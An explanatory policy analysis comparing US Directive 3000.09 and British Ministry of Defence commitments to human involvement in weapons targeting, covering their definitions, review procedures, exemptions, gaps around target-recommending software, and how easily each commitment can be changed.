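# US and UK commitments to human involvement in decisions to attack, and how durable they are

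## Where people take part in an attack, and what kind of promise a policy is

The United States and the United Kingdom both have policies on how far people must take part when weapons select and attack targets. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The British Ministry of Defence has promised "context-appropriate human involvement" since 2022. Neither phrase specifies which decisions in an attack a person has to make. Some critics expect the human role to shrink gradually until it is meaningless, even if the wording stays the same. Whether they are right depends partly on where people take part in an attack, and partly on how hard it is for a government to change the document that contains its promise.

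### From detection to damage assessment

In military usage, "targeting" means choosing targets and matching weapons to them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into deliberate targeting, for targets that planners know about early enough to schedule, and dynamic targeting, for those identified too late to schedule.

On the deliberate track, people make most of the decisions days before an attack. Commanders set objectives and guidance, analysts study possible targets, and specialists work out which weapon would have the desired effect. The staff then write the result into an air tasking order, a schedule of missions that normally covers 24 hours and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Once the overall commander has approved the planned missions, the air commander passes the authority to engage down to the crews, who must follow the rules of engagement,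 the standing orders on when they may use force. Much of the work happens far from the fighting. During the 2011 air campaign over Libya, according to Major General Margaret Woodward, then the head of US Air Forces Africa, a support centre in the United States developed about 75 percent of both her force's targets and its estimates of harm to civilians and their property.

The dynamic track has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain", according to *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a page from The Lightning Press, which publishes military handbooks. The list grew out of a prediction in October 1996 by General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, that early in the 21st century it would be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to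 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

Suppose a surveillance drone picks up a vehicle that may be a mobile missile launcher. An analyst, or a piece of software, notices it (find). Others establish its exact location and whether it is a launcher or something else, such as a fuel truck (fix), then keep a sensor on it as it moves (track). In the "target" step, staff check the vehicle against the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to nearby civilians and choose a weapon, and someone with the authority approves or refuses the strike. An operator then fires (engage). If the weapon accepts commands in flight, the operator can watch the video feed and call off the strike if, for example, a bus pulls up alongside. Otherwise, the launch is the last point at which a person can intervene. Afterwards, analysts judge the damage (assess),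 which determines whether aircraft go back.

A person can therefore affect the strike at five points: setting the rules, choosing the target, approving the strike, watching it and aborting it. A commander who sets the rules governs hundreds of strikes and may see none of them. An operator watching a single strike may have only seconds to abort it. People can also lose control of these decisions for reasons unrelated to machines. The U.S. Air Force warns that staff caught up in the daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

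A promise of human involvement could refer to any of the five. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, interprets the American phrase broadly, as requiring human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to use the weapon, but not manual control of it. A commander could make many of these decisions before launch.

British commanders have a NATO manual, *AJP-3.9*, on how to plan, conduct and assess targeting. The United States agreed to it but reserved the right to follow its own doctrine, which defines a target more narrowly.

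### In the loop, on the loop

Weapons differ in how many of these decisions they take over once activated. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, January 2023) classifies them by the operator's role rather than by how advanced the technology is. The Congressional Research Service matches these classes to the popular phrases about a human and a decision "loop".

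| Class | Who selects the target | The operator's part after activation | Common phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | An operator | Varies; a "fire and forget" missile needs nothing more | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised weapon | The weapon | Can watch, and can step in to stop an engagement | On the loop |
| Autonomous weapon without supervision | The weapon | None needed, and the design may offer no way to step in | Out of the loop |

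The table makes the classes look more separate than they are. The Department of Defense counts an operator-supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon, because it picks its own targets and the operator can only veto them. A semi-autonomous weapon may search for possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time its own shot and steer itself to impact. The operator must still select the target, which may be a single object or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank.

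That definition is hard to apply once the targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If they may, the drones are choosing targets under an approval that a person gave for something else.

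The two main definitions also use different tests, one based on ability and the other on purpose, so a single weapon can meet both. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon is one that "is intended to" engage only what an operator has selected. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril look like an example of this overlap. They can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator must make the final decision on each target, which, as Just Security points out, amounts to running a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. If only a setting or a standing procedure keeps a weapon semi-autonomous, switching it to autonomous use takes very little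 engineering. For many uses, the 2023 directive requires commanders to get approval from top Pentagon officials before making that switch, but this rule could be changed.

Outsiders can rarely tell which class a weapon was in when it fired. Israel's Harpy drone, which finds and destroys radar transmitters, arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon in the early 1990s. Newer cases are less clear. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes. Russia's V2U drone reportedly carries out every step of an attack without a human. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the V2U "fully autonomous" but says in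 the same passage that nobody has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy.

### Software that recommends targets

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets for people to approve, and armed forces do not treat it as a weapon. The 2023 directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems" and relies on a separate military dictionary to define "weapon system". Its rules on testing and training cover a weapon that points out possible targets to its operator. But if the same function runs on a server at headquarters and an officer passes its suggestions to a pilot, the directive does not clearly cover the function, although it still covers a guided weapon that the pilot fires.

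The best-known American system of this sort is the Maven Smart System, built for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a formal program of record, which gives it an established place in the Pentagon's plans and budget. CSIS argues that software which selects targets and directs weapons at them should itself count as an autonomous weapon. The argument is sound for software that acts without an operator. But the definition it proposes keeps the test of acting "without further intervention", so a program that only recommends targets would not count if an officer approved each strike. Elsewhere the paper makes a much broader proposal, that the directive cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". This would cover nearly all targeting software, including systems whose target lists an officer approves.

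Human approval can also be a weaker safeguard than it appears. An officer working from a ranked list does not see what the software left out, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

### Who can change the rules

A department directive is an internal order that the department can change alone. Under the *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) of the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025), the secretary or deputy secretary approves a directive of this kind. The responsible office must check each one every year for consistency with the law and with "the policies of the current administration". The standard timetable allows 160 working days for a new or reissued text, 98 for a substantive change and 51 for a cancellation, though senior leaders can order a faster timetable. The responsible office can go ahead despite other offices'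 objections if it reports them to the official who signs. The department's lawyers have more power, because a text they find legally insufficient must go back for reworking. A chief of staff can approve an uncontested cancellation.

New directives may not exceed 12 pages or contain procedures, but the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 has 24 pages and includes a good deal of procedure. Without a waiver, a reissued version would have to drop much of that material or move it into a lower-ranking "instruction", which an under secretary can sign. The secretary can also set policy by memorandum, outside this process, and the department's website does not show those memorandums to the public.

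A presidential memorandum outranks all of this, but it needs only the president's signature, and a later president can revoke it. On June 5, 2026, one such memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. By early December, no new version was publicly known.

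The British commitment rests on a policy paper and a rulebook, both quoted in a comparison of allied standards by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. The policy paper, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, states the government's position. The rulebook, Joint Service Publication 936 from November 2024, is one of a series that the Ministry of Defence writes for its own military and civilian staff. Ministers can replace either document without a vote in Parliament.

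A statute is harder to undo than a policy. In the United States, both houses of Congress have to pass the repeal, and the president has to sign it unless Congress overrides a veto. In Britain, repeal takes an Act of Parliament. So far, Congress has mostly passed laws about the directive without writing its requirements into statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but the department can still make the change.

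A political declaration to other countries has no legal force, and a government can drop it by saying so or by ignoring it. By late November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the political declaration on military AI that the US State Department issued in November 2023. A treaty is a stronger promise because it is legally binding. A US president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate to ratify one, and no party can rewrite it alone, although most treaties let a party withdraw after giving notice. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Agreements there require consensus, so a single state can block one, and the US government does not support a ban.

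The law of war binds both countries whatever their policies contain. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and must take precautions to limit that harm. The 2023 directive repeats the duty to obey this law, but the duty would remain if the Pentagon cancelled the directive. The law does not replace the promise of human involvement, because none of its rules expressly requires a person to approve each target, and lawyers disagree about how much human judgment it implies.

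### Three ways a commitment can fail

The most direct way for officials to weaken the policy is to rewrite it. They might drop the phrase about human judgment, or keep it and loosen the definitions it relies on. Anyone can compare the old and new published versions, and the American notice requirement also gives Congress an explanation. This visibility does not prevent a rewrite, but it lets opponents see the change and contest it. They could not do so if a secretary made the change in a memorandum that the public cannot read.

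A commitment can also fail because the activity moves outside its scope. A government could follow every word of a rule about weapons while the real choice of targets shifted into planning software that the rule does not treat as a weapon. This could happen without anyone intending it, because engineers put a function where it works best, and a policy written for missiles and drones may not cover that place. Someone reading the policy would not notice the problem, because the text would still be accurate about the things it covers.

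Finally, human involvement can become less meaningful in practice even if the policy's wording stays the same. An officer who must approve a strike every few seconds, with no separate view of the target and no realistic chance of refusing, still counts on paper as the human in the loop. This is nominal oversight, in which a person has too little time, information or authority to change the outcome. It can develop gradually as the number of targets grows and as people come to trust software that is right most of the time. Comparing policy texts cannot detect it, so the evidence has to come from observing how long operators look, what they can see, and how often they refuse.

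## What the American directive requires

The 2023 directive sets conditions for designing, testing and using weapons with autonomous functions. Senior officials must also approve some of these weapons, and much of the text explains how autonomous weapons are approved. The directive does not ban them or require a person to approve each engagement.

People have often mistaken the directive for a ban. Kahn (2023) reports in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that Human Rights Watch called the 2012 text "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons", and that some Pentagon leaders treated its review process as a barrier to building them. When the 2023 text was released, Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon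 system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The confusion continued in June 2026, when a department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule. Just Security interprets it as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. More accurately, such a weapon is unauthorised until officials approve it, and the directive does not require them to announce an approval.

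### Design, testing and limits

The directive's main requirement is that the armed services design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. Because the clause covers commanders as well as operators, a commander's decision to send the weapon can count as that judgment. The clause requires engineers only to make such judgment possible. Under a separate clause, anyone who authorises, directs or operates the weapon must act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

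The services must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries countermeasures. They must look for unexpected behaviour and, where the weapon uses AI, confirm that they can reprogram it quickly with new data. After later changes, they must test again to check that the safety features still work. These tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will perform as expected, a phrase that Human Rights Watch (2023) considers weaker than the "ensure" of the 2012 text. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The directive does not define "acceptable" numerically, but it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

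A weapon must also complete its engagements within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or ask the operator for more input. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, concludes in *NOTEWORTHY*, his annotated edition of the directive, that the department cannot field a weapon without limits in time and space. But the directive sets no maximum, so a commander can satisfy the clause whether they intend a drone to search one valley for an hour or a province for a week.

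The United States gave a reason for the time limit in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the UN weapons talks. If the two sides agree a ceasefire after a commander authorises an attack but before the weapon strikes, even a hit on the authorised target could be an unintended engagement.

The duty to break off governs how the weapon is programmed, so it does not guarantee that a person can call off an attack. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, call for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither rule requires the switch to work after launch, when the enemy may be jamming the radio link. Only an operator-supervised weapon must, by definition, let its operator step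 in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

The controls must show a trained operator which actions the person performs and which the machine performs, and give feedback on the system's status. The relevant staff must be able to inspect and explain the technology and data sources. The services must also certify that operators have learned what the weapon can do. The emphasis on training comes partly from accidents in which Patriot air-defence missiles shot down friendly aircraft. The United States cited studies of those accidents as evidence that such failures often result from operator error, which better training and adherence to procedures could prevent.

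Outsiders have little evidence on whether programmes meet these standards. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, described an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that the Pentagon's AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow its AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included tools for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage. The guidelines apply well beyond weapons, so the finding does not prove that any weapon breached the directive, but it weakens the assumption that engineers will follow a written requirement.

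### Senior review, step by step

Those standards apply to every weapon the directive covers. Certain autonomous weapons also need senior review, which works as follows.

1. The service that wants the weapon decides whether it needs review, with the help of a flow chart in the directive. A working group of officials from across the department can advise. If the service concludes that the weapon is exempt, purchasing rules are supposed to make it document that conclusion.
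2. If the weapon does need review, the service sends a request to the under secretary for policy.
3. Before formal development, three officials must all approve: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. They check that the design allows appropriate judgment in the way the service plans to use the weapon, that it respects the limits on time and area, and that it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.
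4. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. Plans no longer suffice. The service must have demonstrated that people can exercise appropriate judgment with the actual controls, training and procedures, and lawyers must have finished their review.
5. If later changes to the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take the weapon well outside what the officials approved, it has to go through both reviews again.

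The first review comes fairly late. Formal development begins only after a programme's technology has matured, and Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive does not cover the earlier laboratory work, pre-prototypes and field experiments. A service can build and try out an autonomous weapon before any of the three officials has to review it. But it needs their review before using the weapon in war, because "fielding" includes putting a prototype into operational use.

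Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, provided they have no mode in which the department intends them to work autonomously.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel targets.
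- Autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by disrupting electronics.

The "materiel" that may be targeted includes aircraft and vehicles, according to Scharre, and both often have people inside. Scharre also points out that the exemption for defending uncrewed craft omits the condition about sudden or massed attacks, which makes it looser than the one for defending crews.

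The directive allows autonomous weapons designed to attack people, but the three officials must approve them, as with any other weapon that is not exempt. Human Rights Watch wants such weapons prohibited outright.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any one of the four reviewing officials. Scharre calls this an "escape clause". The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers, although the secretary must now notify Congress of each one. The duties on design, testing and lawful use still apply after a waiver, but the service that wants the weapon would be the main judge of whether it had met them.

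Nobody outside the government knows how well the review works. Human Rights Watch quotes a department spokesperson as saying in 2019 that the directive had not yet required any weapon to be reviewed. At a briefing in January 2023 an official declined to discuss individual weapons, and two months later Kahn found no evidence that anything had changed. The services may have had nothing that needed review, or they may have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. Either way, as of early 2023 there was no public example of officials deciding that a weapon left too little room for human judgment.

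### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to:

- cyber capabilities, whether autonomous or semi-autonomous
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone without weapons
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as laser-guided or wire-guided ones
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

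Some of the systems the directive exempts make no choices about targets, so a policy on autonomy would add little. The reason for exempting others is less obvious. A mine goes off when someone or something triggers it, perhaps long after the soldiers who laid it have left. An unarmed drone can find the people whom another aircraft then kills. The law of war still applies to all of these systems, but the directive's rules on design, testing and review do not.

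The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch notes that it does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

### How American officials read "appropriate"

American diplomats had explained the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" before the 2023 revision kept it. Meier (2016) argued in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, a statement to the UN weapons talks, that the relationship between people and a weapon runs through its whole development and use and "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target". The US delegation therefore preferred its phrase to "meaningful human control", which many other delegations were using but which it considered too subjective to help.

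Two years later, the United States went further in a paper that called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because no single level of judgment suits every weapon, battlefield or function. It said less human involvement might sometimes be better, as with the Phalanx gun, the Aegis combat system and Patriot missiles, whose automatic functions can hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner.

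The paper also distinguished judgment from control. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still exercise "little, if any, judgment" by reflexively pressing a button to approve each strike the machine recommends. Conversely, automating routine tasks can give the operator more time to understand the situation. Automation can even carry out human intentions better by taking control away from the operator. The paper cited an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

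On this view, people can exercise judgment when they set a weapon's limits. The paper compares a commander who confines an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex with one who fires artillery at an area that is itself a lawful target. Engineers can also restrict a weapon to targets with a signature that civilian objects generally lack, such as the emissions of a military radar. The United States described the wording as "a deliberate decision to permit weapons that are programmed to make 'decisions'" about targeting.

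There is a good case for this flexibility. A rule that a person must approve every shot would leave a ship nearly defenceless against a volley of missiles seconds away. The same rule might lead staff at a headquarters approving hundreds of strikes into the reflexive button-pressing that the paper criticises. The United States also argued that rapid changes in technology could soon make fixed standards obsolete, and that a weapon too indiscriminate to use today might, with later technology, put fewer civilians at risk than the alternatives. A flexible standard also lets reviewers ask for more than a fixed minimum, such as a working abort link on a drone meant for cities.

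The case against the standard is that nobody can prove a breach. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what an appropriate level is or who determines it. A critic would have to show that people exercised less judgment than was appropriate, and the department can always reply that less was appropriate in that context. The delegation's complaint that "meaningful human control" is subjective applies equally to its own phrase. The 2018 paper also predicted that, as engineers improve autonomous functions, using them will be "more appropriate than manual control" in more situations. People could therefore make a smaller and smaller share of decisions without the department departing from its standard.

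This objection is right about the phrase but not about the whole directive. An investigator with access could establish whether a service tested a weapon, whether the right officials signed, and whether the weapon had limits in time and area. Senior review also partly answers the question of who decides, for weapons that go through it. The button-pressing example suggests a minimum, since an official who accepted reflexive approval as sufficient judgment would contradict the government's published explanation. But that explanation is in a diplomatic paper, which does not bind the Pentagon and which outsiders cannot enforce. To make the phrase testable, officials would have to record for each weapon which decisions people make, how long they have to make them, and what they can see.

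### The gap around targeting software

The directive covers headquarters software that recommends targets, such as the Maven system, only if the software counts as part of a weapon system. Otherwise, the directive's requirements for design, testing, operator interfaces and senior review do not apply. The law of war still governs the strike, and staff are still expected under the department's AI principles to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

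Suppose a program suggests a building, an officer approves it, and a pilot releases a guided bomb at the building's coordinates. The bomb is a semi-autonomous weapon, because it engages only a target that a person selected, and it may satisfy every clause of the directive. Yet the most error-prone part of the attack may have been the program's suggestion, and the directive's testing rules might never have applied to it.

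In a July 2026 CSIS proposal, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande called for counting software that selects targets as an autonomous weapon. They argue that the existing definition already depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered a revision of the directive, gives their argument some support because it requires people to be able to monitor and correct AI systems themselves as well as the munitions they direct.

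The CSIS paper aims to speed up the adoption of autonomy. Ukrainian and Russian forces may need three to six people to hit one target with a single small drone, and CSIS considers software the only way to reduce that number. The paper urges the US military to start experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Under the paper's definition, software that acted alone would need senior review unless an exemption applied.

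Noah Tan's article in Just Security, also from July 2026, is the closest thing to a published objection, though it does not reply to the proposal directly. Tan thinks the directive needs tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, starting with how narrowly an operator must define a target group. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update, told NOTUS that the department had drafted the text to adapt to new technology. But Tan also accepts that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected systems rather than in any single weapon, and that the directive does not clearly classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. An essay from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes the directive as necessary but too limited in scope and depth, given recent progress in AI.

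A practical objection is that senior review would be too slow for software. Under the current rules, a substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms can send it back through both reviews. Developers may change targeting software far more often than a missile, and three of the Pentagon's most senior officials could not examine every update. The department could instead apply the directive's clauses on testing, interfaces and training to any software that nominates targets, and keep senior review for software that can direct an attack without an operator. This would cover programs that only recommend targets, which the CSIS definition leaves out.

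### Four systems under the directive

| System | Class | Senior review | Where people exercise judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition sent at a chosen target | Semi-autonomous weapon | Exempt | Selecting the target |
| Ship's close-in defence gun in automatic mode | Operator-supervised weapon | Exempt for defending the ship | Switching it on, watching and stopping it |
| Drones that pick targets within an area | Autonomous weapon | Before development and before fielding | Setting the area, period and type of target |
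| Headquarters software that recommends targets | Decision-support system, not plainly covered | None, if it is not a weapon system | Approving or rejecting each recommendation |

A loitering munition is a drone that can circle before diving into its target. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing an operator-selected target after losing the data link, according to Just Security. For such a weapon, the directive requires realistic testing, usable controls, trained operators and a legal review, but it does not require a person to confirm the final dive. If the manufacturer added a mode in which the drone was meant to choose its own targets, the exemption would end, even if operators seldom used that mode.

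The close-in gun tracks and fires at incoming missiles. Its crew decides when to put it in automatic mode and must be able to stop it, but nobody has to approve each burst. The exemption depends as much on how the gun is used as on the gun itself. It would still apply if the Navy mounted the gun on an uncrewed vessel to defend that vessel against missiles, but an automatic mode meant for attacking people on shore would need both reviews.

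The drones would require the most work from the department. Suppose a commander sends them to destroy any tank they find in a valley over the next two hours. They count as autonomous because the commander has specified a class of target rather than a particular group. Giving an operator a veto over their attacks would not exempt them, because they are being used to attack rather than defend. Reviewers would have to ask whether the sensors can tell a tank from a tractor, what the drones do when the two hours run out, and whether the commander understands how they fail. Approval for use in open desert would not automatically extend to a city, where the surroundings might differ enough to require new reviews. Even if the deputy secretary waived the process, the drones would still need limits on where and for how long they could operate.

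How the directive applies to the headquarters software depends on what the department counts as part of the "weapon system". As long as an officer approves each target and passes it to a pilot, the department can treat the software as a planning tool. The directive then does not specify how long the officer must look at each target or what evidence the screen must show. If engineers connect the software directly to armed drones and remove the officer's approval, the software and drones together can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. That combination meets the definition of an autonomous weapon system and should go to senior review, even if the department had already cleared the drones alone as semi-autonomous.

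## What British policy requires, and how its wording has changed

British policy covers more technology than the American directive. The Ministry of Defence's November 2024 rulebook applies to most of the AI that the armed forces build or buy, including software that recommends actions to commanders, but it does not list unacceptable weapons. Ministers used to promise something that sounded firmer than current British policy, which lets people exercise control entirely in advance by setting the limits within which a weapon picks its own targets.

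### Human control in the 2010s

For most of the 2010s, British doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that did not exist. A 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, and the 2017 publication that followed it (Joint Doctrine Publication 0-30.2), described an autonomous system as one capable of "understanding higher-level intent" and choosing its own course of action on that basis. The 2011 note added that such a machine would in effect be self-aware. A drone that flew to an area, recognised a tank and attacked it would not have counted as autonomous, because it would only have been following its programmers' rules.

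Britain said that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Under this definition, that assurance was easy to keep, because it ruled out almost nothing that engineers could then build. In 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence complained that the definition differed from those of most other governments and asked ministers to change it, but they declined.

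A second assurance did not depend on the definition. Ministers told Parliament in 2013 that the operation of weapon systems would "always be under human control", and the 2017 doctrine repeated the assurance. The word "always" ruled out exceptions, but "control" could mean either that a person approves each shot or only that a commander decides when to launch.

By 2022, official bodies were using lower thresholds for autonomy. POST's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022), a briefing from Parliament's science and technology office, gives the definition used by the ministry's laboratory. Under that definition, a system is autonomous if it uses AI to determine its own course of action, even if it does not understand anyone's intent. The UK Government's Defence AI Strategy of the same year had a five-level scale from "human operated" to "highly autonomous". At the highest level, a system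 makes independent decisions within goals that people have defined. The tank-hunting drone could count as autonomous under either approach.

### From control to involvement

The current wording dates from June 2022, when the Ministry of Defence published the policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* alongside the strategy. The paper requires "context-appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". According to the paper, this could mean real-time supervision or control "exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters".

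The ministry gives the example of a ship that may need defences that open fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a human could react. The United States justifies its automatic guns in the same way. But the British wording is not limited to defence, to emergencies or to targets without people in them. Under the 2022 text, a commander could provide enough human involvement by setting the operational parameters for drones, such as giving them two hours to destroy any tank in a valley, if officials judged that appropriate to the context.

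This was a weaker promise of human control than ministers had made in the 2010s. "Context-appropriate" replaced "always", and a person can be involved in an attack without being able to change its outcome. The paper's ethical principles are firmer. In them, the Ministry of Defence calls the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes "essential" and forbids the use of any AI system without clear lines of accountability. The "duty holder", the official who answers for the system's risks, must be satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to those risks.

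An annex on lethal autonomous weapons repeats the assurance that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. The wording had barely changed since 2017, but its meaning had. Britain had once promised not to build a machine that understood intent. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, quoted in the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the government defined fully autonomous weapons as ones "that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside of human responsibility and accountability". Under that definition, Britain was promising not to build a weapon with less human involvement than the ministry considers appropriate.

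The newer promise is stricter in one way, because it applies to weapons that engineers can build. It is also circular, because the ministry decides how much human involvement is appropriate and therefore which weapons are "fully autonomous". The American definition ignores how tightly a commander has limited a weapon, so a weapon can be autonomous under that definition but fall outside the British category. British forces could use such a weapon while a minister truthfully says that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons.

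The government's language had changed by 2023. According to Forces News' *UK has no intention of developing fully autonomous weapon systems*, the former cabinet minister Theresa Villiers asked the defence procurement minister, James Cartlidge, in the House of Commons that year to agree that weapons should "always be subject to direct human control" and never operate autonomously. A minister had volunteered a similar promise ten years earlier, but Cartlidge replied with the 2022 wording and did not accept hers.

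*Killing By Code*, a briefing on British military AI programmes by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the formula "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and argues that nobody can know how it will work in practice. The second complaint is stronger. The policy does exclude some weapons, such as one that nobody has set limits for or one that no official answers for. But few commanders would want such a weapon, and outsiders cannot use the formula to tell whether a more ordinary one has too little human involvement.

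### The Lords committee and the government's reply

A second House of Lords committee, on AI in weapon systems, examined the policy in 2023 and published *Proceed with Caution* that December. The Ministry of Defence replied two months later in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024).

The committee's first major criticism was that Britain had no working definition of an autonomous weapon, which made it hard to form policy or negotiate with other states. The committee proposed a definition of a "fully" autonomous weapon that was close to the American one but limited to lethal force. A weapon with some autonomy in steps such as identifying or engaging targets would be "partially" autonomous.

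The government refused to adopt any definition. It feared that campaigners would use an official one as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, which it called "a threat to UK Defence interests". It also objected that the proposal classed weapons by what they could do, regardless of the controls on them, so a ban could cover a weapon that its operators never allowed to act autonomously. That is a reasonable concern about how to draft a ban, but a poor argument against having a definition, because the United States has had one since 2012 and has not used it to ban anything. The government accepted that the committee was not proposing to use the definition in that way.

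The committee and the government were closer on human control, at least in their wording. The committee wanted control at every stage of a weapon's life, particularly in selecting and attacking targets, and asked the government to commit to "meaningful human control" in every AI-enabled autonomous weapon that Britain deploys. The Ministry of Defence replied that it was already committed to ensuring such control "through context-appropriate human involvement", which put the word "control" back into its central promise. But the government did not accept the committee's emphasis on the moment of attack. It said that involvement happens at many points, wherever qualified people use their judgement to influence, direct or limit a system. It also said that a battle at sea or a fast air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would.

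The committee's bluntest criticism was about openness. The government had described transparency and challenge as central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case". It wanted ministers to publish the papers of the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts and officials, and to have the panel examine autonomous weapons. The government accepted that it had more to do, promised to publish the minutes of the panel's six meetings, and said that autonomous weapons were already within the panel's remit. That may have been formally true, but the ministry had stated in 2022 that the panel took no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

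The panel could not have blocked that policy either, because it is only advisory. Its chair is the second permanent secretary, the senior civil servant whom it advises. Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) reported, from panel minutes the campaign group had obtained under freedom of information law, that the guidelines for putting the ethical principles into practice were still in draft. The minutes recorded "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction" for developing them, and independent members had repeatedly raised the panel's lack of transparency.

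The government's answers to the committee's other main requests were mostly promises to continue existing work.

| What the committee asked for | What the government answered |
|---|---|
| Train operators well enough to override a weapon | Agreed, but said they need less technical knowledge than engineers |
| Show Parliament that legal reviews can handle weapons that keep learning, and set thresholds for a new review | Said a new review would follow "material changes" to a weapon, and gave no thresholds |
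| Lead efforts towards a swift international agreement | Said the law of war already provides an effective framework, and supported further UN talks |
| Publish annual spending on military AI | Said AI costs are very hard to separate from wider programmes, and was looking for ways to estimate them |
| Give Parliament enough time and information for scrutiny | Promised to engage, and to share secret material through "appropriate mechanisms" |
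| Engage with the public on AI-enabled autonomous weapons | Said defence does not usually consult the public at large, and pointed to its work with experts and civil society |

### What the rulebook permits

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence turned the policy into instructions for its staff in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually called JSP 936. JSP 936 bases policy on "the importance of meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. A footnote adds that there must always be human involvement that "achieves meaningful human control over the operation and effects of the autonomous system".

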